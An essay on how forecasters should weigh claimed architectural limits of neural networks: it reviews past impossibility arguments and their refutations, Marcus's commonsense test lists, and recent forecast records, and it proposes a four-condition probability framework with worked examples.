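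Claims about a narrow operation have lasted longer than claims about a broad capacity, mainly because many of the narrow ones are proved. Unproved narrow claims failed quickly. GPT-3 could do sums in the same year that Bender and Koller said a pure language model couldn't, while the claim about systematic behaviour lasted 34 years. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) made another narrow claim, that language models don't truly understand multiplication however much data they train on. Its example was a two-billion-parameter model that still made many mistakes after training on 50 million arithmetic records. The next year Deng's team taught a far smaller model to multiply nine-digit numbers. Narrow claims are easy to test and to train for, whereas some broad claims survive partly because nobody has agreed on a test.

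### Lawrence Chan's list

In June 2025 Lawrence Chan, responding to Apple's puzzle paper, listed six earlier claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks. They included Minsky and Papert's theorems, Marcus's argument about fully connected networks, and the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for systems that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) used the phrase as a joke, but many readers took it for a real insult.) Chan also mentioned the claim that transformers can't learn about causes from statistical data, and the practice of finding simple problems that people can solve and models can't.

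The remaining claim came from statistical learning theory. From the 1990s to the mid-2010s, theorists pointed out that neural networks have a high *VC dimension*, which roughly means they can fit almost any labelling of a large set of examples. In the worst case, a learner this flexible needs an enormous amount of data to find a general rule. Real data turned out to be much easier than the worst case. Guerzhoy raises the same point against the proof that human-like intelligence is intractable to learn.

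Chan thinks critics who make such arguments usually grant that networks do impressive things, show that they fail in a theoretical or toy setting, and conclude that the impressive things are an illusion produced by memorised examples. In Chan's view, a good critic would rely on a strong empirical trend or a theorem that applies to real systems. The critic would also explain why the proposed limit doesn't stop models from doing what they already do well, such as writing code, why it should matter later, and why it will last while researchers are trying to remove it.

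Almost none of the claims in the table meet the last condition. LeCun did argue that no amount of training would bring the error rate to zero, but he overlooked the possibility of correcting errors after they occur. The condition may be too strict, though, because a critic can seldom show that nobody will ever find a workaround, even when that is true.

Chan suggested three better candidates for a lasting limit: the computing power and data that training requires, models' sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, and their general unreliability. If progress did stop, Chan expected the evidence to build up from many such problems rather than from a single paper.

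### Does a code interpreter vindicate the critics?

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks would fall short on their own, and he proposed *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine networks with symbolic programs. He doesn't accept that the record counts against this position. Marcus (2025) argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the industry has now built such systems.

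Marcus has a good case that he made this exception in advance. In 2018 he described deep learning as one tool among many and called for combining it with symbols, and in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) he explicitly exempted models "hybridized with symbolic systems" from his criticism. His opponents had rejected such hybrids outright. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, and said that recent progress had come from data, not from people putting programs inside. In 2023 OpenAI gave its models a code interpreter, which lets them run Python programs. Chollet agrees that the combination is neurosymbolic.

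The hybrids also work better. At its launch in July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 scored far higher with tools than without them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a hybrid planning system that used nearly a hundred times less energy than a language model. The models in Apple's study had to work without writing code on the puzzles where their accuracy collapsed.

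The reply is that the capability arrived anyway, mostly because the networks improved. A Python interpreter contains no knowledge about the user's problem. The network decides when to use it, writes the program and interprets the result. On this view, a network that uses an interpreter is no more a hybrid than a mathematician who uses a calculator. Someone told in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall" would also have expected much less progress than followed. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, has long argued that general methods with more computing power beat knowledge that people build in by hand. According to Scientific American, he still thinks that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part is "probably a mistake".

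Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from Marcus's own collaborator, the computer scientist Ernest Davis. His *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists a 2023 study of GPT-4 on maths and science problems, in which the model could use either a code interpreter or the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha. In October 2024 Davis followed it up with o1-preview, which had neither tool. He concluded that o1-preview did very much better, according to a reader who quoted him in a comment on Marcus's newsletter. Training a network to reason had helped more than giving an older one symbolic tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had no tools when it outperformed a prize-winning classical planner.

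Marcus is right that hybrids are useful and that Hinton was wrong to dismiss them. But a model that does better with a tool may still be able to do the task without it, so the Grok 4 scores are weak evidence that networks can't manage alone. Marcus also now defines hybrids very broadly. He counts trying several solutions and combining the results as a symbolic technique, and he suspects that even GPT-4 wasn't a pure network because it may have had symbolic safety filters. Under that definition, hardly any product could refute the claim about pure networks. He does make one testable prediction, that adding a code interpreter to a language model won't be enough for artificial general intelligence and that keeping the language model at the core may be a mistake.

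The Riemann proof has set off the same argument. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but gives much of the credit to Alpöge's months of guidance, to Lean, and to mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote for Lean. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess. The comparison understates what Claude and Alpöge did, because Lean can't choose how to approach a proof. OpenAI released mathematics in October, and Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that nobody outside the company knows how the system that produced it works or how often it fails. That complaint is fair, and without this information outsiders can't yet tell how much of the success would carry over to other fields.

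### Which claims people remember

Half the rows in the table end in "refuted", but that doesn't measure how often such arguments fail, because people remember impossibility claims mainly when somebody later does the thing. Limits that everyone accepts become engineering advice. For example, nobody writes articles about the correct argument that averaging word vectors can't preserve word order.

The rows aren't independent either. Reasoning models overturned the claims about planning and stored programs at about the same time, and they also weakened the arguments about single passes and accumulating errors, so these four outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. Marcus and LeCun each appear in several of the disputes, so one person's bias could affect several rows.

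The intervals between claim and refutation are shorter for recent claims partly because of when the counting stopped. A claim from 2025 can be in the "refuted" column only if it was refuted within about a year, and any that will take longer to refute are still open. Progress has probably sped up as well, but we can't tell from the table by how much.

Successes have their own selection effect, since AI companies may choose famous problems that happen to suit their systems. Mowshowitz's post on the Riemann proof quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, as saying that this doesn't explain the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky says that for three decades people had named such a proof as a warning sign of very capable AI, and that a week before it appeared, forecasters still expected one in about 2035.

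### Marcus's questions as a fixed sample

One way to reduce these problems is to use a list of questions written before later models existed. Marcus published two such lists. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), he had GPT-2 continue short prompts. Its continuations gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two, and English as the fluent language of a person who grew up in Hamburg. Marcus concluded that training on data alone had so far failed to produce understanding and that researchers should consider other approaches.

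Later that year, Marcus and Davis (2020) did the same with GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 added that the person was now dead. In another, taken from a 1972 doctoral thesis, Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one. A sensible continuation is that Jack will make Janet take it back. OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague ran the prompts. Marcus and Davis published all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. The tests covered about 80 prompts, most of them at two settings of the model.

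The blogger Scott Alexander reran some of the failures on an improved GPT-3 in *My Bet* (2022). Davis and Marcus responded by rerunning the whole GPT-3 list in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) tested GPT-4 on Alexander's selection.

| Model | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Whole GPT-3 list, 157 tests | 71 (45%) |
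| GPT-3, 2022 version | Whole GPT-3 list, 80 tests | 40 (50%) |
| GPT-3, 2022 version | 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 |
| GPT-3, 2022 version | 6 that GPT-3 had failed | 4.5 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | The same 15 | 15 |

Alexander's results look much better than the rerun of the whole list because, as Davis and Marcus explained, he retested only failures, which can show improvement but not decline. These models' output is partly random, so even an unchanged model would get some of its old failures right on a second try. The whole list also included prompts on which GPT-3 got worse. In 2020 it correctly answered that six frogs, less two, plus three, make seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

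On the fairest version of this test, two years of work on GPT-3 brought a gain of only five percentage points under strict grading. This supports Marcus's objection to the idea that each new version simply fixes the last one's mistakes. GPT-4's perfect score a year later is evidence for that idea, and the questions it answered correctly included the one about Jack's top, which was half a century old.

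Both results have flaws. An earlier model had failed all 15 questions, and by 2023 they were on the web along with long discussions of the right answers. One reader reported that GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded versions, which is reassuring but a very small check. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the whole list on GPT-4 or a later model. Some of the prompts were also poor tests. Someone who says "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" is unlikely to finish with "English", since Americans rarely mention that they speak it. When Alexander asked the question plainly, GPT-3 gave English as the likely first language.

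Marcus replied to Alexander in 2022 that his point was about general weaknesses in physical, social and practical reasoning, which he said remained even though later models had fixed some of the examples. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many such failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) because he also expected them to find many failures. The psychologist Steven Pinker added in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that even if every new GPT avoided its predecessor's blunders, this would not show that the models were getting close to general intelligence.

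Pinker's point is logically correct, but it means that no list of questions could count against the critics. The bet would have been a similarly poor test, because a determined critic can find some failure in any system, including a person. A better test would be to have the same critics write a new list for each model and record how many attempts they need to find each failure. Marcus thought there might be fewer "absolute howlers per attempt" with GPT-4, but nobody seems to have kept such a count.

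### Promises that failed

Supporters of neural networks also have a poor record. In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was paying for Rosenblatt's work, expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The Navy expected the first machine, which would read and write, to take about a year and cost $100,000. Neural networks did not write fluently until about sixty years later.

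Hinton told *The Guardian* in 2015 that representing thoughts as lists of numbers offered a plausible path to human-like reasoning, and said of future systems, "Basically, they'll have common sense." Four years later, GPT-2, which represented text this way, couldn't count trophies. Sholto Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning, and less than a month of the year remains.

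These failures are easy to overlook because a single success, however late, refutes a claim that something is impossible, but no one can show that a promise without a deadline has failed. Hinton's path to common sense, for example, looks much better now than it did in 2020. Promises with a date are easier to compare with the critics' claims, and the Navy's estimate for a machine that could read and write was off by longer than any interval in the table.

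## How much weight a forecaster should give such an argument

A forecaster should estimate how likely a claimed architectural limit is to keep neural networks from gaining the capability by a particular date, then adjust the forecast by that much. The forecaster can't simply trust either side, because critics have usually overstated these limits and supporters have promised too much too soon.

### Four conditions

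Let q be the probability that the limit *binds* at the forecast date, meaning that it really does keep the systems of that time from having the capability. Four conditions must all hold:

1. **The result is sound.** The proof is correct, or the observed failure is real and doesn't come from a faulty test.
2. **It covers the systems that will exist.** In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that machines can't match minds, because any consistent formal system of a certain complexity has a true sentence it can't prove. That result covers ideal logical systems. Lucas also had to assume that a real program behaves more like one of those than like a person, who makes mistakes and overlooks things.
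3. **The task needs the operation that the limit blocks.** Bruce Edmonds used a theorem about learning to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This sounds like bad news for AI, but it allows a program to outperform people in every situation a person will ever meet.
4. **Nobody finds a workaround in time.**

Multiplying the four probabilities gives q, provided the forecaster estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. The forecast is then

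(1 − q) × p₀ + q × p₁

where p₀ is the chance of the capability if the limit doesn't bind and p₁ is the chance if it does. Even without the limit, the capability may fail to arrive because it costs too much or nobody tries to build it, so p₀ is less than 1. Refuting an impossibility argument therefore doesn't show that the capability is coming. And p₁ can be slightly above zero because a system may pass the forecaster's test without really having the capability, for instance if the answers were in its training data.

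The examples of Lucas and Edmonds come from *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). The paper recommends breaking predictions into parts because experts judge better that way, and because rival experts often argue past each other until someone finds the hidden assumption they disagree about.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a forecaster has two questions to answer. The first is whether, by a certain date, an AI agent will improve over six months in an office job as much as a new employee would. A critic says no, because networks forget old material when they train on new material. The second is whether a standard transformer will be able to tell, without writing intermediate text, if a string of 200 bits contains an even number of ones. The critic says no again, citing the work on why transformers fail to learn parity.

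All the numbers below are illustrative. Both cases start from p₀ = 0.6 and p₁ = 0.05.

| | Office job | Parity in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| The result is sound | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| It covers the systems of that date | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The task needs the blocked operation | 0.4 | 1 |
| No workaround arrives in time | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| q | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Forecast | 0.57 | 0.18 |

In the office case, the critic's result covers training on new material alone, but developers may mix in old material. The job may not require changing the weights if good notes are enough. Many companies are also looking for a solution. The argument therefore lowers the forecast by only three percentage points.

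The parity argument affects the forecast much more because the task is the exact operation the argument rules out, and the model isn't allowed to use the obvious workaround of writing out the steps. Some doubt remains because small changes to a model's design have overturned results about parity before, and someone might adapt the method that taught GPT-2 to multiply without written steps.

A proof can raise the probability of only the first condition. In the office case, raising it from 0.95 to 1 would lower the forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points, while raising the chance of no workaround from 0.3 to 0.9 would lower the forecast to 0.51. Few of the broad arguments come close to the q of about 0.55 needed to cut a forecast from 0.60 to 0.30, which requires a probability of about 0.86 for each condition if all four are equal.

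The method can also make q too small, because people tend to estimate each condition separately. If the limit still applies to the leading systems in five years, that may be because researchers looked for a replacement and failed, which would make a workaround less likely too. Raising the last figure in the office case from 0.3 to 0.6 would lower the forecast to 0.54.

### Three years or seventeen

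Minsky and Papert's 1969 judgement that multilayer networks were "sterile" stood for 17 years until backpropagation refuted it. It would have helped a forecaster in 1969 predict whether such networks would be useful by 1972, but it would have badly misled one making a forecast about 1990.

The date mainly affects the fourth condition. Suppose that, until a workaround arrives, its chance of arriving is the same each year, with even odds that it arrives within m years. The chance that none has arrived after t years is then 0.5^(t/m). The table applies this formula to the parity case, keeping that case's other numbers the same.

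| Forecast for | Even odds of a workaround within 1 year | Even odds within 17 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 3 years ahead | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 10 years ahead | 0.60 | 0.29 |

In practice p₀ would also rise with time, so the real differences between the rows would be larger.

The hard part is estimating m. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish *grind*, which is progress through hard work and resources, from *insight*, which needs an unexpected idea. Managers can often predict grind fairly well. Armstrong and colleagues chose the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody could predict the insight. Twelve years later, a dinner companion asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of it was still several years away. Aaronson advised against being sure of such things, and woke the next morning to news of the proof.

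If a workaround needs only more computing power or more training examples, a forecaster should give a fairly narrow range of dates for it. If it needs a new idea, the range should include both much earlier and much later dates.

### Counting past claims

A forecaster can check q against a *base rate*, the share of similar claims that held up. The 20 claims in the table of verdicts give very different base rates depending on which ones the forecaster counts as similar.

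| Claims counted | Still standing |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Without three proved results about restricted systems | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Also without the two undecided claims | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Also treating the four that reasoning models upset as one | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Of the 15, only those clearly made by 2023 | 0 of 7 |
| The same seven, three years after each appeared | 3 of 7 (43%) |

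The two broad claims that still stand date from 2025 and 2026, so they have had little time to fail. None of the seven older claims still stands. Seven cases are too few to justify an estimate of zero for the chance that such a claim will last. One common correction adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the count, which gives one in nine, or 11%.

The last row is more relevant to a three-year forecast. The claims about multilayer networks, systematic behaviour and forgetting all lasted more than three years before failing. But they date from 1969 to 1989, when far fewer people were working on neural networks, so 43% is probably too high for a claim made today. Because there are only seven cases, reclassifying one would change the figure by 14 percentage points.

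These rates are useful mainly as a warning. A forecaster whose q is 0.8 for a broad, unproved claim should have a good explanation of why the claim is different from past ones. Multiplying q by the base rate would be a mistake, because the four estimates already reflect much of what the forecaster knows about past failures.

### Limits that a trend already includes

If the starting figure of 0.60 comes from extending a trend, it may already reflect the limit, in which case applying the formula would count the same argument twice.

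Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years, belongs to a longer trend in computing power that began before chips existed. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, points out that nobody could have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch. Transistors made that limit irrelevant. A forecaster who extended the long trend was already assuming that engineers would replace a technology when it reached its limits, so the limits of vacuum tubes were no reason to lower the forecast.

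Similarly, METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can finish began in 2019 and continued as models started writing long chains of thought. Extending it assumes that developers will keep finding workarounds about as often as before. For the same reason, optimists shouldn't extend the trend and then add extra progress for the breakthroughs they expect.

A simple check can expose double counting. If a forecaster's final estimate is 0.60, q can't be 0.77, because that would bring the forecast down to 0.27 even if the capability were certain without the limit.

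But a trend reflects only the limits that systems have already met. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, for example, did not indicate that it would fail on slightly larger ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law passes this test fairly well because it never depended on one invention. Carlini worried in March 2025 that training models with rewards might be a one-off trick, and progress that depended on a single trick would be easier to stop.

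A trend can also end for lack of money. Carlini gives the example of NASA, whose share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, then halved within the next five and never recovered. Limits of this kind reduce p₀ but shouldn't affect q, because they have nothing to do with the architecture.

### Dreyfus and the experts

Armstrong and colleagues examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts judge best when they get quick feedback, which people predicting human-level AI don't get.

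They also studied several famous predictions in detail, and one critic came out well. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked symbolic AI, then the dominant approach, in *Alchemy and AI*, which he wrote for the RAND Corporation. He predicted that the excitement would fade as early successes gave way to unexpected difficulties. He argued that programs would struggle with ambiguous language because people rely on context and on unconscious processes that the programs lacked. He also thought good chess programs were a long way off.

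Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions "astoundingly prescient" and note that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons. But he had no background in AI, and people in 1965 had reasonable grounds to prefer the experts. By most measures, Minsky and the three other leading scientists who proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1955 should have been more reliable than Dreyfus. They expected that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves.

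Dreyfus went too far when he suggested that computers might be near their limits and that real intelligence would require machines that weren't digital. The neural networks that now handle ambiguous language run on digital computers. Symbolic programs had roughly the weaknesses he described, but the limits he inferred from them didn't apply to the systems that came later. His critique therefore deserved a lot of weight in a forecast for 1975 and much less in one for 2025.

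One success doesn't show that critics are usually right, especially since Armstrong and colleagues chose famous cases. Someone in 1965 who answered "not yet" to every question about AI would also have looked wise for decades. Dreyfus deserves more credit than such a person because he explained which difficulties would arise and why.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

More recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what happened. The forecasters included AI researchers, the general public and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of forecasting geopolitical events.

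| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
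| When AI will solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that the leaders' forecasts would have been quite accurate if people had read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months".

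Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027, partly because Todd suspected that hard problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than problems that need a new idea. This suspicion was an informal version of the claim that language models can't discover anything new, and Todd gave it too much weight. Todd had also been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

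Not all forecasts about AI have been too low. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment or GDP by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on most of the other tests, though it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a six-year-old survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of progress "just right".

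Todd's comparison covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and many of its questions concern mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. It is good evidence against lowering a forecast much because of architectural limits in those fields. It is weaker evidence against doing so for robots or for jobs that take months to learn.

### Six unsolved problems

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an AI system that can think, plan and learn at least as well as a person across nearly all tasks. Some people expect it to take a long time because they think today's models have the wrong design. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes this argument by listing six problems researchers would have to solve first: hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization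 and reliability. It says language models have made no progress on any of them and that making the models bigger won't help.

Results on competition planning problems, ARC-AGI-3 and METR's longer tasks show progress in planning, generalization and reliability, contrary to the claim that there has been none.

The other problems are more serious. No language model has been shown to learn a job over months as a person does, and models need far more words to learn a language than a child hears. The list is therefore still useful, but only for two or three of the six weaknesses it describes.

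Even if all six problems were completely unsolved, it wouldn't follow that AGI is far away. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* itself says the time needed is hard to predict, which is a reason to forecast a wide range of dates, including some early ones.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) makes a similar objection, which is that the time to AGI depends on how different the new approach would have to be. It lists the main steps toward today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. AGI could take decades if it needs a change as large as deep learning, or a couple of years if it needs one more change like chain of thought. The shrinking gaps in this list are weaker evidence of acceleration than they look, because recent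 steps seem important even when they are small, and a similar list made in 40 years might leave out the 2022 step.

Yann LeCun, who also thinks language models are the wrong design, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade. That forecast is defensible for someone who doubts that a workaround will come soon. A forecast of nearly zero is much harder to defend. If p₀ is 0.6, then even with p₁ at zero, q must be above 98% to bring the final estimate below 1%. If all four conditions are given the same probability, each must be above 99.5%. Someone who gives AGI less than a 1% chance in the next several years must therefore think it very unlikely even without the architectural limits, and should explain why.

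Carlini suggests that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit should name in advance an achievement that would change their mind. In 2021 Carlini was fairly certain that models trained to predict the next token could never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and later admitted that this was wrong. For the six problems, this would mean choosing a test for each one now. It also helps if someone other than the forecaster does the scoring. Assessments commissioned by the futurist Ray Kurzweil found 102 of 108 of his predictions correct, while volunteers working for Armstrong and colleagues judged 42% of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true.

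### The case for more weight

Several weak arguments can add up. With six independent limits, each with the same small q as in the office case, the chance that at least one binds would be about 30%, and the forecast would fall from 0.60 to 0.44. The limits are unlikely to be fully independent, since a single new method could remove several. But a forecaster who dismisses the arguments one by one may still underestimate their combined effect.

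The real obstacle may also be one that nobody has identified. Carlini still expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential progress, but admits to having no idea what, because engineers who scale up any technology by many orders of magnitude usually run into problems they didn't foresee. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a long-running Stanford study of AI that says scaling is already reaching its limits. This kind of doubt is reasonable, but it belongs in p₀ and doesn't support any particular claim about transformers.

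Critics have often been right that a particular design, such as the single-layer perceptron, wouldn't be enough to achieve a given capability. Someone deciding whether to invest in one design for the next three years should therefore take a good architectural argument much more seriously than someone asking whether any AI system will eventually have the capability.

The same applies to questions with a narrower definition of success. Marcus thinks current AI couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge. A forecaster in 2025 who thought AI lacked mathematical judgement would have been wrong to rule out a proof by a mathematician working with a model, but might still have been right to rule out a proof by a model working alone.

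Architectural arguments probably deserve the most weight in fields where progress has been slow. According to ITHome, LeCun thinks predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, while most information about the physical world is much less so. Language models have had trouble with household robotics for years despite heavy investment, so a forecaster could reasonably consider a workaround within three years less likely there than in mathematics. The forecast should still allow for systems that combine a language model with a different kind of network, because LeCun's argument doesn't cover those.
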